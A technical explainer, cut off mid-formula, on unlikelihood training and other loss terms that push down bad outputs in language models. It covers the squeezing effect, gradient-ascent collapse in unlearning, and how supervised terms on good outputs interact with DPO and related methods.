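# Unlikelihood training with positive teachers: is it safe to push down bad outputs while supervising good ones?

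## What push-down training is, and why good examples are added to it

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability that a language model produces particular outputs. It gives the model examples of text to avoid, in addition to the text that ordinary training has it imitate. Researchers introduced it in 2019 to reduce repetition. Related methods now remove private data from models, fit models to human preferences and form part of reinforcement learning. All of them contain a push-down term, which is any part of a training loss that lowers the probability of a chosen output. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this broad class of methods negative learning and describes its role as still in dispute.

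Pushing down one output is risky because a model's probabilities sum to one, so other outputs become more likely, and these can include nonsense or different mistakes. Developers usually respond by training on good outputs at the same time, keeping the model close to an earlier version of itself, or both. Whether these measures control the risk is disputed.

### Tokens, losses and KL divergence

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials:

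p(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

All token probabilities have the same denominator, so lowering one token's logit raises the probability of every other token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before that token.

Training changes the network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts with good responses, and the loss is −log p(good token), summed over the response. It is zero when the model gives every good token probability 1. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so low perplexity on a text means that the model gives the text's tokens high probability.

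To measure how far training has moved a model, researchers keep a frozen earlier copy, the reference model, and compute the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, and its value depends on the order in which they are compared. Reverse KL, KL(trained ‖ reference), is an average over the trained model's outputs, while forward KL, KL(reference ‖ trained), is an average over the reference model's outputs.

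Suppose the reference model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and training cuts the last one to 0.0001 and adds the difference to the first. With natural logarithms, forward KL is 0.60 and reverse KL is 0.11. If the last probability keeps shrinking, forward KL grows without limit, while reverse KL never passes 0.11. If training instead reverses this change, raising the last token from 0.0001 to 0.1, reverse KL is 0.60 and forward KL is 0.11. Forward KL is therefore sensitive to outputs that vanish, and reverse KL to outputs that had almost no probability before training. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) draws the same contrast for a student model learning from a teacher. A KL anchor is a penalty on either quantity, added to the loss to keep the trained model near the reference.

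### The original method

*Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the unlikelihood loss. Language models of the time repeated themselves badly with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step. One model, continuing a passage about the languages in a song, listed Spanish and Italian a few times and then repeated "Portuguese" to the end. In greedy continuations from a model with standard training, 44% of four-word sequences were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text.

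Welleck and colleagues blamed the likelihood loss itself. It rewards good probabilities across the whole vocabulary, with little attention to which token comes out on top, and it trains the model only on human-written contexts, never on the model's own output. Their remedy was to choose a set of negative candidates at each step and add a penalty on the probability of each:

loss = −log p(true next token) − α Σ_c log(1 − p(c))

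The negative candidates c are all tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the true next token. This exception keeps the method from penalizing repetition that the human author wrote. The constant α weights the penalty, which is zero when a candidate has probability 0 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1.

A second version trains on text that the model writes. The model receives 50 tokens of a passage and writes the next 100, and any token in a repeated sequence becomes a negative candidate. Fine-tuning took 1,500 updates. Each had an even chance of being a push-down update on the model's own text or an update with the earlier training loss, which includes the likelihood of human text. Both versions therefore paired the push-down term with supervised training.

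The experiments used a 16-layer model and a large collection of Wikipedia articles. Training with the token-level loss cut four-word duplicates in greedy continuations from 44% to 28%, and the sequence-level stage cut them to 6%. Perplexity on unseen articles got slightly worse, rising from 25.6 to 26.9 after the token-level training and ending at 26.7 after the sequence-level stage. The number of distinct words in the continuations rose from 10,800 to 15,400 (human text had 19,800), which suggests that the removed probability did not just shift to a new set of overused words. With beam search, a decoding method that tracks several continuations at once, duplicates fell from 52% to 1%.

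Human raters mostly agreed with the metrics. Crowdworkers preferred the new model to the baseline in 82% of comparisons. When the baseline used nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the most probable tokens, crowdworkers preferred the new model in only 59% of comparisons, which was not statistically significant. A smaller group of language researchers preferred the new model to the nucleus sampling baseline 83% of the time, which was statistically significant.

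### From repetition to content

In *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) applied the same loss to a chatbot's self-contradictions, which are harder for a program to find than repeated words. They used sentence pairs that people had labelled as consistent or contradictory. They trained the model with the ordinary likelihood loss on the consistent pairs and the unlikelihood loss on every token of the contradictory ones.

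Before this training, the chatbot gave contradictions a higher probability than neutral continuations, with average perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7. Li and colleagues suspected that this was because contradictions share so many words with the sentence they contradict. After training, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, and the model gave the neutral continuation a higher probability than the contradiction in 78% of cases, up from 18%. Perplexity on general dialogue rose only from 11.4 to 11.9. In one example, after a remark ending "I do not like running though", the perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9, while that of "I despise running" fell from 29.9 to 9.4.

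In this test, all three types of consistent sentence also became somewhat less probable on average, although the model had trained on such sentences as positives. For one type, sentences that follow from the premise only through a shared underlying fact, perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6. In a second test with full dialogues, the good sentences became more probable, and the perplexity of contradictions rose less than in the first test, from 35.9 to 63.5. So the gap between good and bad outputs can widen greatly whether the good outputs become more or less probable.

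The method is still in use. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) uses it as one of its baselines. *Negative Self-Distillation* (Pei, Wei and colleagues, 2026) builds on it with a negative teacher, a model or prompt that produces flawed outputs the model is trained to avoid. In that paper, the negative teacher is the same model instructed to behave, for instance, like a careless reasoner.

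### The same term in other methods

Machine unlearning means trying to make a trained model forget particular text, such as someone's home address. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) did this by flipping the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that each update makes the text less probable. This method is usually called gradient ascent.

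*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which trains a model on pairs of responses in which people preferred one to the other. Its update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with equal weight on each.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring rule grades them, and each response or token receives an advantage, which measures how much better it did than expected. A negative advantage produces a push-down update. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common variant, the advantage is the response's reward minus the average reward for several responses to the same prompt, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. Training can therefore push down a decent response because the others in its group scored higher. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin,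 Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) was an early link between reinforcement learning and unlikelihood training. It used the absence of repetition as a reward and alternated reinforcement learning with likelihood and unlikelihood updates.

The table gives each method's loss on a bad output with probability p. In the DPO row, "ref" marks the reference model's probability, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the last row, A is the advantage and p_old is the output's probability when the model generated it.

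| Method | Loss | When the downward push weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | −log(1 − p) | As p approaches 0 |
| Gradient ascent | log p | Never |
| DPO | −log σ(β log[p_good / ref_good] − β log[p / ref_bad]) | As the gap between good and bad widens |
| Reinforcement learning, A < 0 | −A · p / p_old | Once p falls a set fraction below p_old, where the method clips the loss |

The losses in the first two rows look alike but behave very differently on unlikely tokens. Under softmax, a token's probability p changes with its own logit at the rate p(1 − p), so the slope of the loss with respect to the bad token's logit is p for unlikelihood and 1 − p for gradient ascent. At p = 0.01, these slopes are 0.01 and 0.99. Gradient ascent pushes hardest on tokens the model was already unlikely to produce, and its loss has no lower limit.

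Published names obscure the difference between unlikelihood training and gradient ascent. Jang and colleagues label their loss "UL", and Rafailov and colleagues call one of their baselines "unlikelihood", but both are gradient ascent on the bad output. A result about gradient ascent does not necessarily apply to unlikelihood training, or vice versa.

### Why supervision and push-down go together

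Some developers started with push-down training and later added good examples. Others started with supervision on good examples and found that it left bad outputs too probable. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *The CRINGE Loss* that toxicity and incoherence persist in models with very large amounts of positive training data, and that relatively few negative examples can reduce them. The likelihood loss has no term for a particular bad output, so it lowers that output's probability only as a by-product of raising the probability of other outputs.

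Others began with push-down and found that it damaged the model. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, wanted to stop a dialogue model from producing malicious replies such as "no one will help you". They minimised the log-probability of those replies, but preliminary experiments convinced them that they also needed the ordinary likelihood loss on normal dialogue, which they weighted at 0.1 in some experiments and 1 in others. With both losses, the share of malicious target sentences that some input could trigger fell from 16.4% to zero on one dataset. For similar sentences outside the training list, it fell from 12.6% to 2%. Perplexity hardly changed. When the weight on normal dialogue was small, common words in the malicious sentences, such as "you" and "are", became improbable in ordinary conversation too, so He and Glass exempted those words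 from the penalty.

Gradient ascent alone can do much more damage. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero, and that forgetting improved only briefly before it also got worse. Jang and colleagues had seen little or no damage in larger models, but they made only a few updates, and they found substantial damage when they tried to remove many texts at once. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark for unlearning made-up facts, tests gradient ascent alone, with a supervised loss on material the model should retain, and with a forward-KL penalty for diverging from the original model on that material.

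Adding a positive term does not always keep a model's output usable. The "unlikelihood" baseline of Rafailov and colleagues maximised the log-probability of the preferred response while minimising that of the rejected one. Asked to summarise online posts, the resulting model wrote the word "when" dozens of times in a row. The researchers attributed this to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood. DPO also favours the preferred response over the rejected one, but it measures both against a reference model and reduces the update once the pair is in the right order. It produced usable summaries.

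These positive terms also differ in what they supervise. Welleck and colleagues raise the probability of the correct token at the same position where they lower the probability of others, and DPO trains toward a better answer to the same prompt. The malicious-reply experiments and the retain set in *TOFU* supervise answers to different prompts, which protects the model's general ability but doesn't teach it what to say in place of the output that training removed.

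### Where the good outputs come from

The positive teacher is the source of the good outputs. It can be a person, as with the Wikipedia articles above, or a stronger model, in which case training on its outputs is called distillation. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) describes two forms of distillation. In the standard form, the teacher writes the text and the student minimises forward KL to the teacher on it. In the on-policy form, the student writes the text and minimises something close to reverse KL. Wang and colleagues show that on-policy distillation also pushes down any token in the student's text that is less probable under the teacher than under the student.

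The teacher can also be the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback on a failed attempt or the correct answer. This is called self-distillation, and it needs no stronger model. However, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) reports that the extra information makes the model's outputs less varied, and that the student inherits this loss of variety. Pei and colleagues object that a teacher that has seen the answer reasons with artificial confidence, so a student that copies it stops expressing doubt and correcting itself. Adolphs and colleagues instead draw an alternative to each bad token from the model's own most probable tokens and train the model to score the alternative higher. They assume that the model's top choices are usually acceptable.

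What the student learns also depends on how much of the teacher's distribution it is trained on. Suppose a teacher gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the training data contain one sample, say the first token, the loss is lowest when the student gives that token probability 1 and the others 0. If the student is trained on the full distribution, the loss is lowest when it matches all three probabilities. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) states that the expected supervised loss on teacher samples equals forward KL to the teacher plus a term that depends only on the teacher, so the two objectives agree when averaged over many fresh samples. A dataset with one good response per prompt, which a model may train on several times, is far from that average, and it contains no target for the alternatives that might absorb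 the probability removed from bad outputs.

### Four tests of safety

The question is whether push-down training is safe with a positive term, a KL anchor, both or neither. Training counts as safe here if it passes four tests, each comparing the trained model with the reference model.

1. The bad output falls. Its probability is lower than before training.
2. The good output does not fall. Its probability is at least as high as before, and not merely higher than that of the bad output.
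3. Bystander outputs do not get worse. A bystander output is one that the loss neither pushes down nor supervises. Flawed bystanders should not gain probability, and acceptable ones should not lose much of it.
4. All this holds over many rounds, when each round starts from the model that the last one left and brings new feedback.

Nearly every published method passes the first test, at least for a while. The second is harder to pass, because a loss based on the gap between two responses can improve while both become less probable. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes this in DPO training, where the likelihood of preferred responses dropped consistently even when those responses were of high quality. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement. NVIDIA included a supervised loss on the preferred responses in its preference training. Displacement does not always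 occur. *ORPO* (2024), which adds a preference penalty to supervised fine-tuning, shows rejected responses becoming less likely while the likelihood of preferred ones holds steady.

Developers often skip the third test because bystanders are by definition outside the training data. If the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability, that probability must have gone to bystanders, and *Rethinking DPO* (2025) confirms such a shift by experiment. The gain may be uneven because, under the squeezing effect, probability taken from an unlikely output tends to collect on whichever output is already the most likely. This helps if that output is a good answer, but if it is flawed too, training has replaced one flaw with another that nobody labelled.

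The fourth test has the least evidence. In *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026), models degraded markedly when they unlearned three sets of facts in succession through gradient ascent. Adding a loss on material the models were meant to retain reduced the damage but did not prevent it.

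## Where the probability goes when an output is pushed down

Gradient training that pushes down a bad token also changes the other tokens' logits, by unequal amounts. With no positive term in the loss, it can take probability from acceptable tokens as well as from the bad one and concentrate all of it on one token, even in a single next-token prediction. If training lowered only the bad token's logit, every other token would gain in proportion to its existing probability.

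### The push on each logit

Let p_b be the probability of the bad token and p_j that of any other token. Gradient descent moves each logit against the slope of the loss, which for the bad token's own logit is 1 − p_b under gradient ascent and p_b under unlikelihood. The other logits have slopes too, because raising token j's logit lowers p_b at the rate p_b · p_j. Multiplying that rate by the slope of each loss with respect to p_b, which is 1/p_b for gradient ascent and 1/(1 − p_b) for unlikelihood, gives the last column of the table for a step of size 1:

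| Loss | Change in the bad token's logit | Change in token j's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −(1 − p_b) | +p_j |
| Unlikelihood | −p_b | +p_j · p_b / (1 − p_b) |

Under both losses, the other logits rise in proportion to their own probabilities, so the logit of the most likely token among them rises most. Ren (2025) gives an intuition for this in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Training can make a token less probable under softmax by lowering its logit or by raising the denominator that all tokens share. Because the denominator is a sum of exponentials, raising the largest logit increases it most.

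Each entry in the second row equals the one above it multiplied by p_b/(1 − p_b), the odds of the bad token. The two losses therefore push the logits in the same direction and differ only in how hard they push. They push equally hard at p_b = 0.5, and at p_b = 0.9 unlikelihood pushes nine times as hard as gradient ascent.

The push from unlikelihood stays moderate even as p_b approaches 1, where the loss grows without limit. The slope of the loss with respect to p_b is 1/(1 − p_b), which also grows without limit. But training changes p_b through the logit, and p_b changes with the logit at the rate p_b(1 − p_b), which approaches 0 as p_b approaches 1. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss with respect to the logit, which is p_b and so never exceeds 1.

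A similar cancellation keeps the push from gradient ascent below 1 as p_b approaches 0, but that push never fades.

### A four-token example

In this example, a model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10 to three acceptable tokens, A, B and C, and 0.05 to a bad token. The table shows the result of pushing the bad token down with a step size of 1. For comparison, the second row shows the result of deleting the bad token and rescaling the rest.

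| | A | B | C | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Bad token deleted, rest rescaled | 0.632 | 0.263 | 0.105 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent, 1 step | 0.708 | 0.208 | 0.072 | 0.013 |
| Gradient ascent, 3 steps | 0.895 | 0.082 | 0.022 | 0.0005 |
| Unlikelihood, 1 step | 0.607 | 0.248 | 0.098 | 0.047 |
| Unlikelihood, about 40 steps | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.013 |

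One step of gradient ascent adds almost 11 percentage points to A, although the bad token loses less than 4. The other 7 points come from B and C, which the training was not meant to suppress. The next two steps are worse, because they take barely 1 more point from the bad token and add 19 to A.

One step of unlikelihood changes very little, because the bad token starts with a low probability. After about 40 steps, the bad token is as unlikely as it is after one step of gradient ascent, and A has risen to 0.72. B and C have lost about as much as they did under gradient ascent, so unlikelihood redistributes the removed probability no better. Its advantage is that it slows down once p_b is small. Each halving of p_b then takes about twice as many steps as the one before, whereas every step of gradient ascent in this example divides p_b by about four or more.

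Whether a particular bystander gains or loses depends on the whole distribution. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, derive a formula for the change in each token's probability when reinforcement learning penalises another token. For a small step, it implies that token j gains only if

p_j + p_b > Σ_i p_i²

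where the sum runs over all tokens, including the bad one. In the example the sum is 0.435. Token A passes with 0.65, while B (0.30) and C (0.15) fail. The most likely bystander always passes. The sum is large when the distribution has a sharp peak, so a confident model leaves fewer winners.

The rule also implies that pushing down a likely token spreads probability across the others, though unevenly. Suppose A is the token to suppress. Its probability of 0.60 already exceeds 0.435, so every other token gains. One step of gradient ascent lowers A to 0.454 and raises the others to 0.362, 0.125 and 0.059. Pushing down an unlikely token, by contrast, can take probability from nearly every token except the most likely one.

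### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named this concentration the squeezing effect. They analysed gradient ascent in logistic regression, which trains only a final layer that maps fixed features to softmax logits. They proved that, for any starting distribution and step size, the penalised class loses probability and the most likely of the other classes gains probability.

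They describe the rest as trends. Likely classes tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is more sharply peaked and when the penalised class is less likely. In the extreme case, every class except the most likely one loses probability. A higher learning rate or a longer feature vector amplifies these effects, because the effective step on the logits is the learning rate times the squared length of the feature vector. A small learning rate can therefore still produce a large step when the feature vector is long.

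Ren and Sutherland illustrated the trends with a 50-class model. When every class had a probability near 0.02, pushing one down spread its probability evenly over the rest. They then gave classes 5 to 11 relatively high probabilities. Pushing down class 11, the most likely, moved probability to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the unlikely classes almost unchanged. Pushing down class 42, which had a probability of about 0.00001, raised class 11 sharply and lowered all the others, including 6, 9 and 10. Class 42 had so little probability to lose that nearly all of class 11's gain came from classes that were not being pushed down. The pattern was even clearer with 1,000 classes, and language models typically have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens.

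The source of the bad examples therefore matters. Fixed datasets often contain rejected responses written by a person or another model, and the model in training may give these very low probability. Its own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it gives high probability. Ren and Sutherland suggest this is one reason preference training tends to work better on a model's own samples. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process both images and text, likewise traces squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected answers that DPO still pushes down too hard when its loss on them is already small.

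### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence in language models comes from DPO, which does not test push-down in isolation because its loss also includes a positive term for the preferred response. Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, paraphrases of each, answers to other questions and random strings of words. All of these became less likely as DPO went on, so some other responses must have become more likely.

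To find where the probability went, Ren fed the model the preferred response one token at a time and recorded the probability of the model's top-ranked token at each position. The summed log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves only from −130 to −90. Ren found the same rise in the top tokens when the preceding text was a random string of words.

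The top-ranked tokens are the ones the model already favoured, and they may not form a good answer or even a sentence. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains why models sometimes repeat themselves after long DPO training. In one of their samples, the model thanks the user for "using me" over and over. If squeezing does cause this repetition, then push-down training can produce the same problem that researchers introduced it to fix.

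Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found the same pattern in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred responses by 11.90 and that of rejected ones by 26.35. The top-ranked tokens gained 5.85, while the rest of the distribution fell by 24.76. These are relative changes, so adding them does not give the amount of probability moved. A response that was already extremely unlikely can lose 25 log units and free almost no probability for other outputs.

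If a sharper peak leads to more squeezing, then longer supervised fine-tuning before DPO should increase squeezing, since it makes the model more confident. Ren and Sutherland compared zero, one and ten epochs of fine-tuning and found that the probabilities of the tracked responses fell faster during DPO when fine-tuning had lasted longer.

They also ran supervised fine-tuning on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO, so that DPO would no longer be penalising very unlikely text. The other responses then fell more slowly, and the top-ranked tokens gained less probability. After four epochs of DPO, this model's answers beat the baseline's in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude, although both judges had slightly favoured the baseline before DPO. Mouiche and Bahi had less success with the same method. Unrelated responses fell by 20.3 log units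 instead of 27.6, but the preferred responses fell about as far as before, by 12.2 instead of 11.9. The low starting probability of rejected responses therefore seems to explain part of the fall in unrelated responses, but it does not account for the whole fall in preferred ones.

Wang and colleagues raise a broader objection, that the mathematical account of squeezing describes a single update and may not predict the result of a full training run. They tested this on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using a bounded method related to gradient ascent that trains only on bad examples. They took the final model's answers to held-out prompts and checked, at each earlier checkpoint, whether the next update would make those answers more likely. At every checkpoint, the push-down updates made them more likely.

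That supports a persistent direction when push-down acts alone. The evidence is limited because push-down was the only training signal, so it had to lead to the final answers by some route. The result shows only that the route was steady. It does not measure whether the answers were good, and Wang and colleagues found different patterns when a positive term was present.

### When several alternatives are likely

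Squeezing is not always harmful. At many points in a text, several continuations are reasonable, and a model may give each a substantial probability. RRV and colleagues analyse a distribution in which N tokens share almost all the probability equally and training penalises one of them. Almost all the removed probability goes to the other N − 1 in equal shares, and tokens in the tail gain a negligible amount.

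In their setting, the likely tokens begin different approaches to a mathematics problem. Penalising a failed approach makes the model more likely to try another one it already knows, rather than write nonsense. They argue that this is a reason to teach a model several ways of solving each problem before reinforcement learning begins.

They tested the idea by fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 64 different correct solutions per question, all written by the model itself. After reinforcement learning, the model fine-tuned on 16 solutions per question solved an average of 48.1% of benchmark problems within 64 attempts, compared with 44.2% for a model without this fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned on two, four or eight solutions did no better than the model without it. The scores fit the argument but don't isolate the effect, because the additional solutions also change what the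 model has learned before training pushes any outputs down.

The equal split matters too. Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the sum of squares is 0.46. When the second token is pushed down, its probability plus the third token's is only 0.4, which is below 0.46, so the third token also loses probability and the first gains everything the other two lose. Having several likely alternatives prevents this only if they are roughly equally likely. Even then, the update moves probability to tokens because they are likely, regardless of whether they are correct.

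### The collapse of gradient ascent

The most severe failures of push-down training came from early work on unlearning, where researchers repeatedly applied gradient ascent to the same texts. *Negative Preference Optimization* documented these failures in 2024 and called the result catastrophic collapse. Its experiments trained Llama-2-7B-chat, a 2023 model, to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the 200 invented authors in *TOFU*, each with 20 questions and answers.

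Success meant closely resembling a model that had never been trained on those authors. A statistical test compared the two models' behaviour on the questions to be forgotten, and a p-value above 0.05, meaning no clear difference, counted as meaningful forgetting. On the 1% task, gradient ascent reached its highest p-value at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. On the 5% and 10% tasks, the p-value stayed below 0.05 and then fell to almost zero. The model moved rapidly away from its original distribution and began to produce gibberish.

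More suppression made forgetting worse, judged by how closely the model behaves like one that has never read about the author. A model without that knowledge still answers questions in fluent sentences but gets the facts wrong. Too much suppression can produce a model that behaves very differently because it gives a probability close to zero to ordinary words as well as to the true answer.

The process did not settle because gradient ascent kept pushing down answers that the model had already unlearned. The paper proves a version of this for a simple two-class model, where the distance the parameters travel grows linearly with the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under the bounded loss that the paper proposes as a remedy. Unlikelihood is similarly slow in the single-softmax calculation, where the bad token's logit falls roughly with the logarithm of the number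 of steps.

That calculation assumes plain gradient descent. The *TOFU* experiments used AdamW, a common optimiser that divides each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients. If unlikelihood were the entire loss and all its gradients shrank together, AdamW's updates would shrink much less than the gradients did. A shrinking gradient is therefore a weaker safeguard in practice than in the example.

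A single softmax also cannot explain why the model's performance dropped on unrelated questions. That drop requires the damage to spread through the parameters that all prompts share. Stopping training early could limit the damage, but *Negative Preference Optimization* found that the right moment to stop varied between cases with no discernible pattern.

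## The view that a supervised term on good outputs makes push-down safe

Those collapses came from a loss that only pushed down bad outputs. Supporters of a positive term argue that such a loss doesn't specify which outputs should become more likely instead, and that supervising a good output directs the removed probability to it. Some go further and argue that the supervised term also keeps unlabelled flawed outputs unlikely.

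### Both terms in one softmax

Let p_g be the probability of the good token, p_b that of the bad token and p_j that of any bystander. The simplest combined loss is

loss = −log p_g − α log(1 − p_b)

This is the token-level loss of Welleck and colleagues with one negative candidate. A gradient step of size 1 changes each logit by the sum of two parts:

| Token | Part from the supervised term | Part from the push-down term |
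|---|---|---|
| Good | +(1 − p_g) | +α · p_g · p_b / (1 − p_b) |
| Bad | −p_b | −α · p_b |
| Bystander j | −p_j | +α · p_j · p_b / (1 − p_b) |

Both parts raise the good token's logit, and both lower the bad token's. For a bystander they conflict, and the sum is positive only if

p_b > 1 / (1 + α)

With α = 1 the threshold is 0.5, and with α = 4 it is 0.2. Below the threshold, every bystander's logit falls in proportion to p_j, so the most likely bystander's logit falls most. This flattens the peak among the bystanders, which is the reverse of squeezing.

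Welleck and colleagues describe the threshold in terms of probabilities, but strictly it applies to logits. A bystander token's probability also depends on the softmax denominator, which can shrink when the logit of a likely bad token falls. Suppose p_b is 0.4, p_g is 0.01 and many unlikely tokens share the rest. One step with α = 1 then makes each of those unlikely tokens about a quarter more likely, even though p_b is below the threshold.

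Bystanders can gain much more when the model is confident in the bad token. In this example α is 1, the step size is 1, and both bystanders, X and Y, are flawed:

| | Good | X | Y | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.900 |
| 1 step | 0.192 | 0.291 | 0.070 | 0.447 |
| 2 steps | 0.488 | 0.267 | 0.068 | 0.178 |
| 7 steps | 0.897 | 0.054 | 0.021 | 0.028 |

After one step, X is more likely than the good token, and X takes seven steps to fall below its starting probability. Stopping training early may therefore replace one mistake with another, whereas longer training removes both.

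Longer training works here because the loss cannot go below zero, and it approaches zero only as p_g approaches 1, which forces every other probability towards 0. If gradient ascent replaces the unlikelihood term, the loss becomes −log p_g + α log p_b, which has no lower bound. Even if p_g stays at 0.3, the loss keeps falling as p_b shrinks. With α = 1, each step raises the good logit by exactly 1 and lowers the bad logit by exactly 1, however far apart they already are. The supervised term is the same in both losses, so the first loss is bounded because of the form of its push-down term.

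These calculations assume that training can set each logit separately. In a network, all tokens and prompts share parameters, and Razin and colleagues found that preferred responses can then lose probability to harmful ones. Reaching the optimum, p_g = 1, would also eliminate the acceptable alternatives along with the flawed ones.

### Supervision as a guard against overrated responses

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive a supervised term in a different way in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually begins by fitting a reward model, which scores responses, to human comparisons. For responses unlike any in the data, the scores are little more than guesses, and some are far too high. A language model trained to maximise the score drifts towards these overrated responses, which is called overoptimisation.

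Their remedy is to choose the policy π (the language model) that does best against a hostile choice of reward model r:

max over π, min over r: η · [E_π(r) − E_base(r) − β · KL(π ‖ reference)] + L(r)

Here E_π(r) is the average reward of the policy's responses, and L(r) measures how badly r fits the human comparisons. The adversary chooses r to give the policy's responses low scores, but it is penalized if this makes r fit the data worse. It can lower the scores of responses that the data do not cover with almost no penalty, so the policy gains little by moving to them. The formula subtracts the average reward of a baseline policy because comparisons determine only differences in reward.

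This looks hard to compute, but it simplifies in three steps:

1. Under certain conditions on the class of reward models, the maximum and minimum can change places.
2. For a fixed r, the best policy is then the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.
3. Solving that relation for r and substituting it back removes the reward model from the problem.

What remains is

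loss = DPO loss + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y)]

The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline policy's responses. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline and call the method Regularized Preference Optimization.

They illustrate the supervised term's effect with three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The data contain only one comparison, in which *a* is preferred to *b*, and *c* is actually the worst response. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of *b* to *a*, so it reaches its minimum once *b* has probability 0, however *a* and *c* share the rest. A model that gives 0.5 to *a* and 0.5 to *c* is therefore optimal under DPO. With the supervised term, the only optimum gives *a* a probability of 1.

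The method comes with a guarantee. With N comparisons, and with high probability, the trained model's average true reward falls short of that of any competing policy π by at most

[k · (C² + 1) + KL(π ‖ reference)] / √N

where k depends on the range of rewards, the complexity of the reward-model class and the chance of failure allowed. C is the coverage coefficient. It compares a reward model's average error on π's responses, relative to the baseline's, with its typical error on the pairs in the dataset, and it takes the worst case over all reward models in the class. The guarantee requires C to be finite. The data must therefore cover the good policy that the model is competing with, but they need not cover every bad response. This is the most attractive part of the theory, because nobody can collect comparisons for every possible flaw.

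The guarantee is weaker than the four tests of safety. It concerns average reward, so a model can satisfy it and still give a rare harmful response more probability than before. It also applies only to the exact optimum for one fixed dataset. The constant k contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5, that factor is about 22,000, so the formula shows how the shortfall shrinks with more data but gives no useful limit on its size for a realistic dataset. The first simplifying step holds for linear reward models, but neural networks may not meet its conditions.

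Liu and colleagues tested the method on two models with about 7 billion parameters. After training, preferred responses had clearly higher log-probabilities than under DPO. GPT-4 rated the answers from the method's models better than those from the DPO models in 56% and 54% of comparisons, but with only 150 prompts per model, neither result is clearly different from an even split.

### Supervised terms in preference training

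Mathematics provides stronger evidence. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama-2-70B-chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 school problems and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. The model solved 55.6% of test problems before training. One round of training gave these results:

| Training | Problems solved |
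|---|---|
| DPO | 61.8% |
| Supervised loss on correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| Supervised loss on correct solutions only | 65.2% |
| DPO and supervised loss together | 73.1% |

The log-probability of correct solutions rose when DPO included the supervised loss and fell when it did not. Supervised training before DPO did not help. Supervised training alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones.

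DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the preferred response starts to lose ground. With r = β log(p / ref) for each response, its loss is

loss = −log σ(r_good − r_bad − λ · max(0, −r_good))

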